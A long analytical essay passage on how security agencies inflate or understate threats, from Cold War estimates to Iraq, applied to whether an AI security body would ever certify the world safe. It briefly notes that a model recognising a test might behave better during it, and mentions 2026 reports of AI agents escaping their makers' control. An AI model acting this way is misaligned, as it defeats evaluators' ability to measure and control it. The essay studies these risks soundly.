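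Leaders can also press the agencies in private, and Garthoff describes two attempts in 1969. A draft estimate contradicted a public statement by Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, about whether a new Soviet missile carried several separately aimed warheads. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the CIA's director to "clarify" it. The analysts changed the wording but kept the finding, and within a year or so every agency agreed that the missile did not carry such warheads. A few months after Kissinger's request, Laird's aide objected to a paragraph stating that the Soviet Union could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The director deleted it, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent.

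The events before an alarm are a better guide to it than who raised it. Four of the seven alarms followed a nasty surprise: the first Soviet ICBM and Sputnik, the missile build-up of the 1960s, and the September 11 attacks, which preceded both the Iraq campaign and the colour-coded alerts. An earlier alarm also followed surprises. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* recounts that the CIA failed to foresee both North Korea's attack in June 1950 and the Chinese intervention that November. The head of the Air Force then said a Soviet attack on the United States was only eight months away. Garthoff adds that official studies usually placed such an attack a year and a half to two years ahead, and that the date kept moving later as the years passed.

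Fear of blame would produce this pattern, but so would honest learning. A country that has just been surprised has learned that it underestimated an adversary, so it should raise its estimate, though it is hard to know by how much.

Mirror-imaging explains the low missile forecasts of the 1960s better than blame or budgets do, and it also explains some of the overestimates. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that analysts in the 1950s expected a huge Soviet fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States was building one, although the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. The same analysts underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range jet bombers, which could reach only America's allies. They expected about 700 by 1958, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many.

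### What brought the estimates down

The bomber gap, the missile gap and the claims about Iraq all ended when spy planes, satellites or an invasion revealed what was in places that had been out of sight. Changes of government had much less effect. The missile estimate stayed far too high during Kennedy's first months in office and became nearly accurate only after the satellite photographs of summer 1961. A new administration did retire the colour-coded terrorism alerts, but not until its third year.

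Rival institutions were often right but could not change the official view. The Army and Navy had the best missile forecasts in 1960, the Energy Department understood what Iraq's tubes were for, and the international inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme before the invasion. Historians know from the record of these dissents that better judgments were available at the time.

Agencies can sometimes correct an inflated estimate without new photographs. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a review. The armed services' first submissions totaled even more than the old figure, but when the CIA asked them to justify their numbers in detail, they often could not. By May all the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".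 Nobody's budget depended much on this number, which may be why persistent questions were enough to correct it.

Analysts can also know that a forecast is wrong and fail to change it. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that their forecasts of Soviet long-range forces were plausible for each weapon but added up to more than the Soviet Union was at all likely to pay for. They could not tell which weapons it would give up, so the forecasts stayed high. By 1986 they had a statistical method that lowered the total without requiring them to predict which weapons would be dropped. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but the proposal failed. Garthoff finds that the forecasts were still inflated in December 1988.

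In that December estimate, the agencies also missed a shrinking danger. They wrote that they had detected no changes that clearly showed new ideas about security taking hold under Gorbachev. Less than a week later, he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. CIA analysts had written in June that there was "a good chance" of such cuts by the end of the decade, but joint estimates needed the agreement of agencies that took a darker view. Caution towards a rival with thousands of nuclear warheads was reasonable, but the agencies wanted much firmer evidence of a Soviet retreat in 1988 than they had wanted of a Soviet missile build-up in 1957.

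The June ban ended quickly because of conditions that were mostly absent in the other cases. Its burden fell on one company, which had a strong reason to object and knew more about the product than the government did. Benjamin Friedman's theory predicts a more balanced debate in those conditions. The department could also examine the model itself, whereas the agencies of the 1950s had to guess about factories they had never seen.

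### What happened to the programmes

After the bomber gap, the B-52 production goal fell below its level before the Senate hearings. But Kennedy kept his enlarged missile programme after the missile gap disappeared, and the war in Iraq was under way before anyone could show that the weapons did not exist. Calls for more defence spending also continued after the Soviet spending figures were corrected in 1983. The Defense Department kept publishing *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated annual, until 1990. Garthoff complains that it did not adequately describe the opposing American and allied forces.

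A programme that continues after an alarm has passed may have had other justifications. Minuteman missiles were easier to protect than bombers and cheaper to keep ready than the first ICBMs, so the United States would probably have built many of them anyway. The alarm can account only for any missiles beyond that number, and nobody knows how many those were.

The extra missiles may also have helped to create the danger they were meant to meet. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when they might partly have been a response to American ones. The similar numbers don't prove that the American build-up caused the Soviet one, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting equality. But if they were responding to it, the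 two great errors of the period are connected, because an overestimate helped to justify the American build-up and the agencies then underestimated the Soviet response.

### The trouble with famous cases

The seven cases are well known because something went wrong or became a public quarrel, so they can't show how often agencies exaggerate. Garthoff's history gives some idea of the distortion. Besides the bomber and missile gaps, it lists nine errors in American estimates of Soviet strength in the 1950s:

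- **Too low:** military spending, manpower early in the decade, medium bombers, and uranium production.
- **Too high:** submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, manpower late in the decade, and the early stock of nuclear weapons.

None of the nine became a public issue or had much influence on policy. The agencies guessed too high in seven of the eleven cases on the full list, but someone who knew only the two famous errors would conclude that they always did. Famous alarms may also be the most likely to attract voters, money and historians, whether ordinary errors tend to be too high or too low.

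Accurate warnings get even less attention. In Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Alex Bollfrass observes that inquiries and news investigations expose failures "rather than the baseline of competence". Bollfrass points out that American agencies had predicted decades in advance roughly when North Korea would be able to hit the US mainland. The press mostly covered their failure to predict particular tests.

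Exaggerations that nobody believed are also missing from the seven cases. Benjamin Friedman thinks alarmism is a regular feature of American politics but "rarely works". If he is right, the cases make alarm look more persuasive than it usually is.

### Counting the errors

Counting many judgments, including the dull ones, avoids most of this problem. Nuclear weapons suit this approach because analysts asked the same question about dozens of countries. Miller (2021) collected US judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80 percent were correct. A judgment counted as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the forecast period, usually ten years, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Miller left out 54 judgments that were too vague to score. Readers can use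 the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* to work out whether the errors among the other 199 were overestimates or underestimates.

| Period | Judged that a country would seek the bomb | Wrong | Judged that it would not | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–1966 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

In the 1950s the agencies exaggerated badly, often by suspecting friendly countries such as Canada, Belgium and Sweden. In the 1960s they made more errors in their reassuring judgments than in their alarming ones, but only because they made twice as many reassuring judgments. About 12 percent of the reassuring judgments were wrong, compared with about 16 percent of the alarming ones.

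The share of correct judgments rose from 56 percent in 1958 to 92 percent in 1960. The improvement came before Kennedy became president, and the new spy satellites mostly photographed other nuclear programmes. There were also few new people in charge, since in both years eight of the thirteen members of the board that supervised the estimates had served since 1957. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. This is good evidence that an institution can correct an inflated estimate without a scandal or a new source of photographs. It probably helped that no American armed service stood to gain from a Canadian bomb.

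Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes and found a much stronger lean towards underestimates. By this count, agencies since the 1960s have underestimated a programme ten times as often as they have overestimated one, which would make the overestimate of Iraq a rare exception. Bollfrass looked at how far programmes had progressed, while Miller looked at what governments intended, so the two results needn't agree. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, so the ratio may be based on few American or British errors.

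*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), a Canadian study, is the largest study of real forecasts outside the nuclear field. It covers about six years of reports by one intelligence unit, which attached numerical probabilities to most of its forecasts. Experts on each subject then checked what had happened. The analysts had put 94 percent of the forecasts on the right side of even odds. They were underconfident, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. They did not tend to overestimate how likely events were, since the average probability they gave was within one percentage point of how often the events occurred.

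A high score is easier to get on easy questions, and one of the published examples is a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear. When they put these back with partial scores, accuracy fell only a little. The results may not extend to other agencies. Jeffrey Friedman cites a study of 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts in which Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

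In Jeffrey Friedman's own experiment, officials tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. For example, half of a group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was too high for 244 of them. Careful analysis may remove this bias, since the Canadian analysts' finished reports did not show it.

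The direction of error therefore seems to depend on the subject and the decade. American forecasts of new Soviet long-range weapons were too high for most of the 1970s and 1980s, according to the CIA's own review, while Bollfrass finds that agencies tended to underestimate nuclear programmes. None of these studies scored what politicians told the public, and the claims about Iraq's tubes exceeded the evidence most clearly when they were made in public.

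### Misses and alarms in other countries

Other countries have missed real dangers on a larger scale than the American cases suggest. Bollfrass finds that continental European agencies got half of their nuclear estimates wrong. Britain did far better but still underestimated Pakistan, even though British and American intelligence had been watching A. Q. Khan, who ran the network that supplied nuclear technology, since his time as an importer.

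Israel's intelligence failure in 1973 resembles the American one of the 1960s. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could attack Israel's airfields in depth, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts held to this view while both armies gathered at the borders, and both attacked on 6 October. Like the Americans who thought a few hundred missiles would satisfy Moscow, they relied on their own reasoning about what the other side should need. In the Soviet Union in 1941, the leader rather than the analysts was at fault. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade.

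Other governments exaggerate threats too. Behind the Soviet intelligence alert of 1981 was a fear that the United States was preparing to strike first. History News Network describes interviews in which virtually all the former Soviet officials questioned said they had believed this. They had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and relatively poorly protected, which would make sense if the missiles were meant to be fired before they could be hit. Soviet intelligence ran the alert in secret, so whatever caused it, it was not an attempt to persuade the public.

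## Would an AI security body ever report that the world is safe?

American officials have often been slow to report that a danger had shrunk. The terrorism alert level never fell to green or blue in nine years, and in December 1988 the intelligence agencies still saw no clear change in Soviet thinking. Ord and MacAskill's plan for humanity depends on a much larger finding of the same kind. Someone would have to judge that existential risk as a whole, including the risk from AI, was low and would stay low. The argument that this judgment might never come has four premises and a conclusion:

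1. Humanity should put off large, irreversible choices about what is of value until it reaches existential security.
2. It can know that it has reached existential security only if some institution reports it. For the risk from AI, that would be an AI security body.
3. The body would lose money, powers or standing by issuing this all-clear.
4. Outsiders see too little of the evidence to issue the all-clear themselves, or to show that the body is wrong to withhold it.
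5. So the all-clear may never come, and the choices may stay postponed however safe the world becomes.

Ord and MacAskill argue that humanity should reach safety before making irreversible choices. Benjamin Friedman and Rosenberg argue that security agencies in general have reason to keep the danger they focus on looking serious, and Friedman adds that secrecy protects them from correction. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, including the application to AI and the idea that humanity would need an official certificate of safety.

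### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejects the plan in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that irreversible change often comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, and that within a few decades their combined effect is enormously expensive to undo. Car-centred cities, for example, developed without a vote as millions of people bought the cars and houses that suited them, and rebuilding those cities around trains would now cost a fortune. To prevent all such change for centuries, some authority would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks this would take much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would deserve the name "world government".

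Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if a hundred countries each had a veto, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to move on, the chance that they all agreed would be about 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰). He quotes Felix Stocker, another critic, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

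The all-clear has the same weakness, because a temporary arrangement continues until someone declares its purpose complete, and the people who could do so have grown comfortable with things as they are. Hanson also quotes Ord, who writes that managing existential risk will require institutions with the latest information about coming risks, "capable of taking decisive actions". Such institutions would hold both the evidence and the emergency powers, so they would have more to lose than a purely advisory body by declaring the emergency over.

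Ord shares some of Hanson's concern. In the same passage, he warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism. He guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be safer. Such rules might prevent catastrophes but would not stop the slow drift Hanson describes.

Others defended the long reflection in an EA Forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (Schubert, 2021). One commenter thought it could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that are irreversible even in principle. This would remove most of the need for supervision, but someone would still have to decide which changes to forbid, and that would be another official finding with consequences for whoever made it.

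Another commenter worried about an endless reflection but preferred it to human extinction or a future that had lost most of what people now value. Hanson replied that he would rather have an unconstrained version of the world in his book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains do the work, than an eternal long reflection. The disagreement is therefore partly about values, and better institutions would not settle it.

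### What a quiet record can prove

Even a body with no interests of its own would struggle to issue an honest all-clear, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't reject is called the 95 percent upper bound, and it solves

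(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the annual risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

It would therefore take about 3,000 quiet years to show that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year. Even 0.1 percent a year is not very safe, since it comes to about 9.5 percent over a century. Ord's example of a good start, 1 percent per century, is about 0.01 percent a year and would take 30,000 quiet years to confirm. Confirming MichaelA's constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year from the record alone would take 300 trillion years, 300 times the trillion years it was meant to cover.

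After a century without catastrophe, the true risk might be 3 percent a year or zero, and the record alone can't show which, so the upper bound is not an estimate of the risk.

The formula also depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly. It treats the risk as the same every year, but companies release more capable models every few months. If each generation of AI is a new hazard, the count of quiet years starts again with each one. It also assumes that somebody would be around to record a catastrophe. Nobody would survive to record an extinction, so anyone who counted would find only quiet years, however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

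A quiet record also measures the risk with precautions in place. If a town has had no floods since it built a dam, that doesn't show it would be safe without the dam. Similarly, if governments responded to an all-clear by lifting precautions, they would create conditions that the record did not cover.

The method works much better for natural hazards. MichaelA quotes Ord's remark that 100 centuries is only 5 percent of the time humanity has survived, which makes the total about 200,000 years. Dividing three by 200,000 gives an upper bound on the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural causes combined of 0.0015 percent a year, or about 0.15 percent per century. The problem that only survivors can do the counting applies here too, but the record is far longer than the few years available for advanced AI.

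### Evidence that works faster

Near misses could shorten the wait because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose one in a hundred serious losses of control over an AI system would grow into a catastrophe. An annual catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent would then correspond to a near-miss rate of 10 percent a year. Thirty years without a near miss would put an upper bound of 10 percent on that rate (3/30), and therefore an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the catastrophe risk. Establishing the same bound from the absence of catastrophes alone would take 3,000 years.

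No one knows the real ratio for AI, and the method fails if companies hide their near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the British government would look at how to identify and report near misses. The thirty quiet years have not begun yet, since there was a series of reports in 2026 of AI agents escaping their makers' control.

Tests provide evidence faster still, because the rule applies to trials as well as years. If a model completes three million independent tests without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in a million. But if the model then does a billion tasks a year, that bound allows a thousand dangerous failures a year. The tests also have to resemble real use, and a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it.

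The best evidence of safety would be an understanding of why the danger had gone. Engineers certify a bridge by calculating the loads it can bear, without waiting thousands of years to see whether it falls. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) offers an argument of this kind for the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

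Jebari and Adler use Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. If the hypothesis is false and the risk stays at that level in every century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 percent. They report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that almost nobody has defended the claim that the risk will fall, and that its supporters appeal to vague causes such as greater wisdom.

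They propose global institutions that could settle disputes between states. They argue that such institutions would make war between great powers less likely, slow arms races, including one over AI, and make it easier to agree on global rules. Several theories of international relations predict that something like this will emerge. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, for example, expects a world state within about 200 years.

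If Jebari and Adler are right, a judge could have good reason to think the risk had fallen without waiting anywhere near 3,000 quiet years. But they concede that the size of the reduction is hard to predict, and global rules would not help much if engineers didn't know how to control a very capable AI. Creating such institutions might also be one of the irreversible choices that the long reflection was supposed to inform.

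If Thorstad's doubts are justified, an honest body would never report that the world is safe, because the danger would never pass. Outsiders could not easily distinguish that body from one protecting its budget.

### Reasons to expect an all-clear

The argument assumes that an AI security body would feel pressure to exaggerate, but governments and companies may prefer it to be reassuring, because ministers want economic growth and companies want to release their products. Benjamin Friedman's theory also suggests that governments would tend to regulate AI too little, because restrictions burden a few companies heavily and help everyone else slightly. With spending on defences against AI, a few benefit greatly and everyone else pays a little, so a government could regulate AI too lightly while spending too much on protection from it.

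On this view an all-clear might well come, but decades too early. That would defeat the argument's conclusion without making anyone safer.

Officials also like to take credit for success. When the Department of Homeland Security ended its terrorism alerts for finance and transit, it announced that security had improved. A body that studies several dangers may lose little by declaring one of them solved, because it can move its staff to another. But it might then keep looking for new dangers, as NATO did. Western leaders were happy to say that the Soviet threat had ended, yet Friedman notes that the alliance produced various new justifications for itself after the Soviet Union collapsed.

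If an AI security body declared the world safe from existential risk as a whole, it would have no other danger to move on to. It could still have work, because Ord's idea of existential security includes lasting safeguards against future dangers, and somebody would have to maintain them. The body would probably lose its emergency powers, but it might keep most of its staff and budget. This weakens the premise that the body would lose by certifying that the world is safe.

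Another reply is that the body may be right to withhold the all-clear. Suppose that keeping a restriction on AI for another year costs $10 billion, and that someone values the harm from an existential catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, which is surely too low. The restriction is then worth keeping if it lowers the chance of catastrophe that year by more than one in 100,000. Almost no evidence available today could show that the reduction is smaller than that.

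An honest body could still report that the annual risk was probably below one in a thousand while recommending that the restriction stay. Excessive caution can also be dangerous if it keeps emergency powers in place so long that they become the kind of permanent bad government Ord fears.

The most damaging reply is that reflection need not wait for a security body to declare the world safe. Ord himself thinks people may start on questions of value now. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, in which the reflection comes before irreversible decisions of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. If only those decisions have to wait, people could start reflecting without such a declaration.

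According to the EA Forum entry on the long reflection, Stocker and Hanson object that some irreversible decisions may also come before humanity is safe. A commenter in the discussion of Hanson's article gave the example of launching a superintelligence with the values humanity held in 2025. People with better values might later regard that as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived. Another commenter suggested that a pause of several decades on the most powerful AI could count as a long reflection, in which case the reflection would happen before humanity was safe.

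None of these replies fully solves the problem of delay. If governments come to see questions of value as something to settle later, work on them can lose attention and money even though nobody has forbidden it.

### The British and American bodies

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from advances in AI. It can't complete that mission while AI keeps advancing, so it has no natural end. But a danger that proves smaller than expected is also a surprise, so the mission doesn't specifically reward alarm.

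The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, is a research organisation inside a government department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their release, informs policymakers and funds research. It has reason not to offend AI companies, because it relies on working closely with them for early access to their models, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But it also has reason to overstate the risks, since its importance grows with the government's concern.

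That concern rose sharply in late 2026. On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by its two directors. Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

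Burnham kept the qualification when he quoted the letter, unlike the American officials who dropped the doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes. He went further in his own words, saying the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, though he added that he did not wish to be alarmist. The conclusion he quoted has no probability or date, so nobody will be able to score its accuracy.

The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That standard is reasonable, because the people who rely on a safety technique should have to show that it works. But an institute could repeat that sentence every year unless it also said what evidence would be enough.

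According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute will also publish details of new international standards. This fits the theory that alarm brings money and influence, but a sensible government would equally do this if the danger had grown. The Budget came before the letter was published, so the money was not a response to the public warning.

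The same government also wants to promote AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a single package meant to spread AI to "every postcode", help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats. An institute inside such a government has reason to think that reassuring findings would be welcome too.

The AI Security Institute's published measurements are more useful than its mission for judging whether it exaggerates. It found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The finding is alarming, but other testers can check the numbers, and later measurements could be reassuring.

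The American centre shows more signs of pressure to keep quiet. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports.

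Two former officials told reporters that the White House had recently begun asking the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, since a president might give an assessor more money if he controlled its findings.

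The centre is small and publishes little, which counts against the idea that it is using fear to grow. This doesn't show that it has concealed a danger, because a small organisation that keeps losing its directors might publish little for ordinary reasons. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one company it tests doesn't want it to disappear. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, the centre would be harder to silence, but also harder to close if the danger passed.

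### Remedies and their record

Separating the people who assess a danger from those who hold emergency powers over it removes one reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't correct shared assumptions or remove the fear of blame. During the missile gap controversy, the CIA, which had no missiles of its own, forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did, but its forecasts were still much too high. It also wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

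It can even remove a restraint on false alarms. If Ridge was right that the Department of Homeland Security was reluctant to raise terrorism alerts, one likely reason is that it heard the complaints about their cost. An assessor that never hears such complaints may be too willing to risk false alarms.

Neither country fully separates the two roles. The Commerce Department houses the American centre and imposed the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Holding both posts should help the institute's findings reach ministers quickly, but if the Taskforce adopts a policy on Leung's advice, it could be awkward for Leung to report later that the policy was unnecessary.

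Independent access to evidence has the best record of any remedy. Satellite images disproved the missile gap, and international inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme. But the inspectors could not stop the war, so access can correct an estimate without changing the policy. AI should be easier to inspect than a Soviet missile base, because testers can examine a model directly if its developer allows it. The British government plans to support AI verification, the new field of checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Institutes in several countries would also help, because a government that silenced its own could not as easily silence the others.

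Rival teams have a mixed record. Team B found real faults in the official estimates of the Soviet threat, but often replaced those estimates with worse ones. A fairer contest over whether to give an all-clear would provide two teams with the same evidence, and have one make the best case that the danger had fallen and the other the best case that it hadn't. The teams would need to argue about questions that tests could settle, which Team B couldn't do when it argued about Soviet intentions.

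Officials can also commit in advance to the conditions for standing down. Bush's colour-coded alert system had no such conditions. The American AI centre used a related method when it chose its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the results reversed its earlier message about cost. A government that restricted a model could promise to lift the restriction if independent testers with full access spent 1,000 hours on it and found no way to get more help with hacking from it than rival models already gave.

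Conditions like these work best for single models. If officials set them years ahead for AI as a whole, developers could train their systems to pass the chosen tests, and the tests might not cover new dangers. Officials could also choose a condition that nobody could meet, such as using a record without incidents to prove that the annual risk was below 0.1 percent.

Expiry dates force officials to justify an extension, but the justification can still be weak. The Department of Homeland Security kept renewing its terrorism bulletins for most of a decade, then let them lapse before the war with Iran. Expiry dates therefore suit restrictions better than warnings. People burdened by a restriction will object if it is renewed without good reason, but letting a warning lapse may leave people less informed when the danger returns.

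Scoring forecasts could expose exaggeration much sooner than waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose an AI security body gives a 20 percent chance to each of 50 incidents over the next year. If its forecasts are accurate, about ten should happen. If the incidents are independent and only three happen, the body has probably been overstating the danger, because three or fewer would happen only about 0.6 percent of the time if the forecasts were accurate. If 20 happened, the same method would expose understatement.

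The accountability experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that such scoring can improve judgment as well as measure it. The British institute already measures how many months open models lag behind the best closed ones, and it could publish forecasts of that gap. A good record on such forecasts would be only a modest reason to trust the institute on larger questions, because forecasting next year's models is very different from forecasting the survival of humanity.

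Benjamin Friedman doubts that governments can remove self-interest from debates about threats. He would rather bring in new participants with opposing interests. He expects these debates to be more balanced when a war is unpopular, or when tight budgets make defence compete with health care and other programmes. To preserve those conditions, he proposes limits on the president's war powers, caps on military spending, less secrecy, stronger budget agencies and rules against borrowing to pay for wars.

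Some of this would carry over to AI. If AI security had to be funded from a fixed security budget, other agencies would have a reason to question inflated claims. Publishing the rules of the American review system would let companies and researchers challenge them. AI companies already have the motive and the expertise to contest a restriction, as Anthropic did in June.

But Friedman's method depends on people who can organise to defend their interests. The people who would gain most from a well-timed long reflection, and those who would lose from a false all-clear, have mostly not been born.
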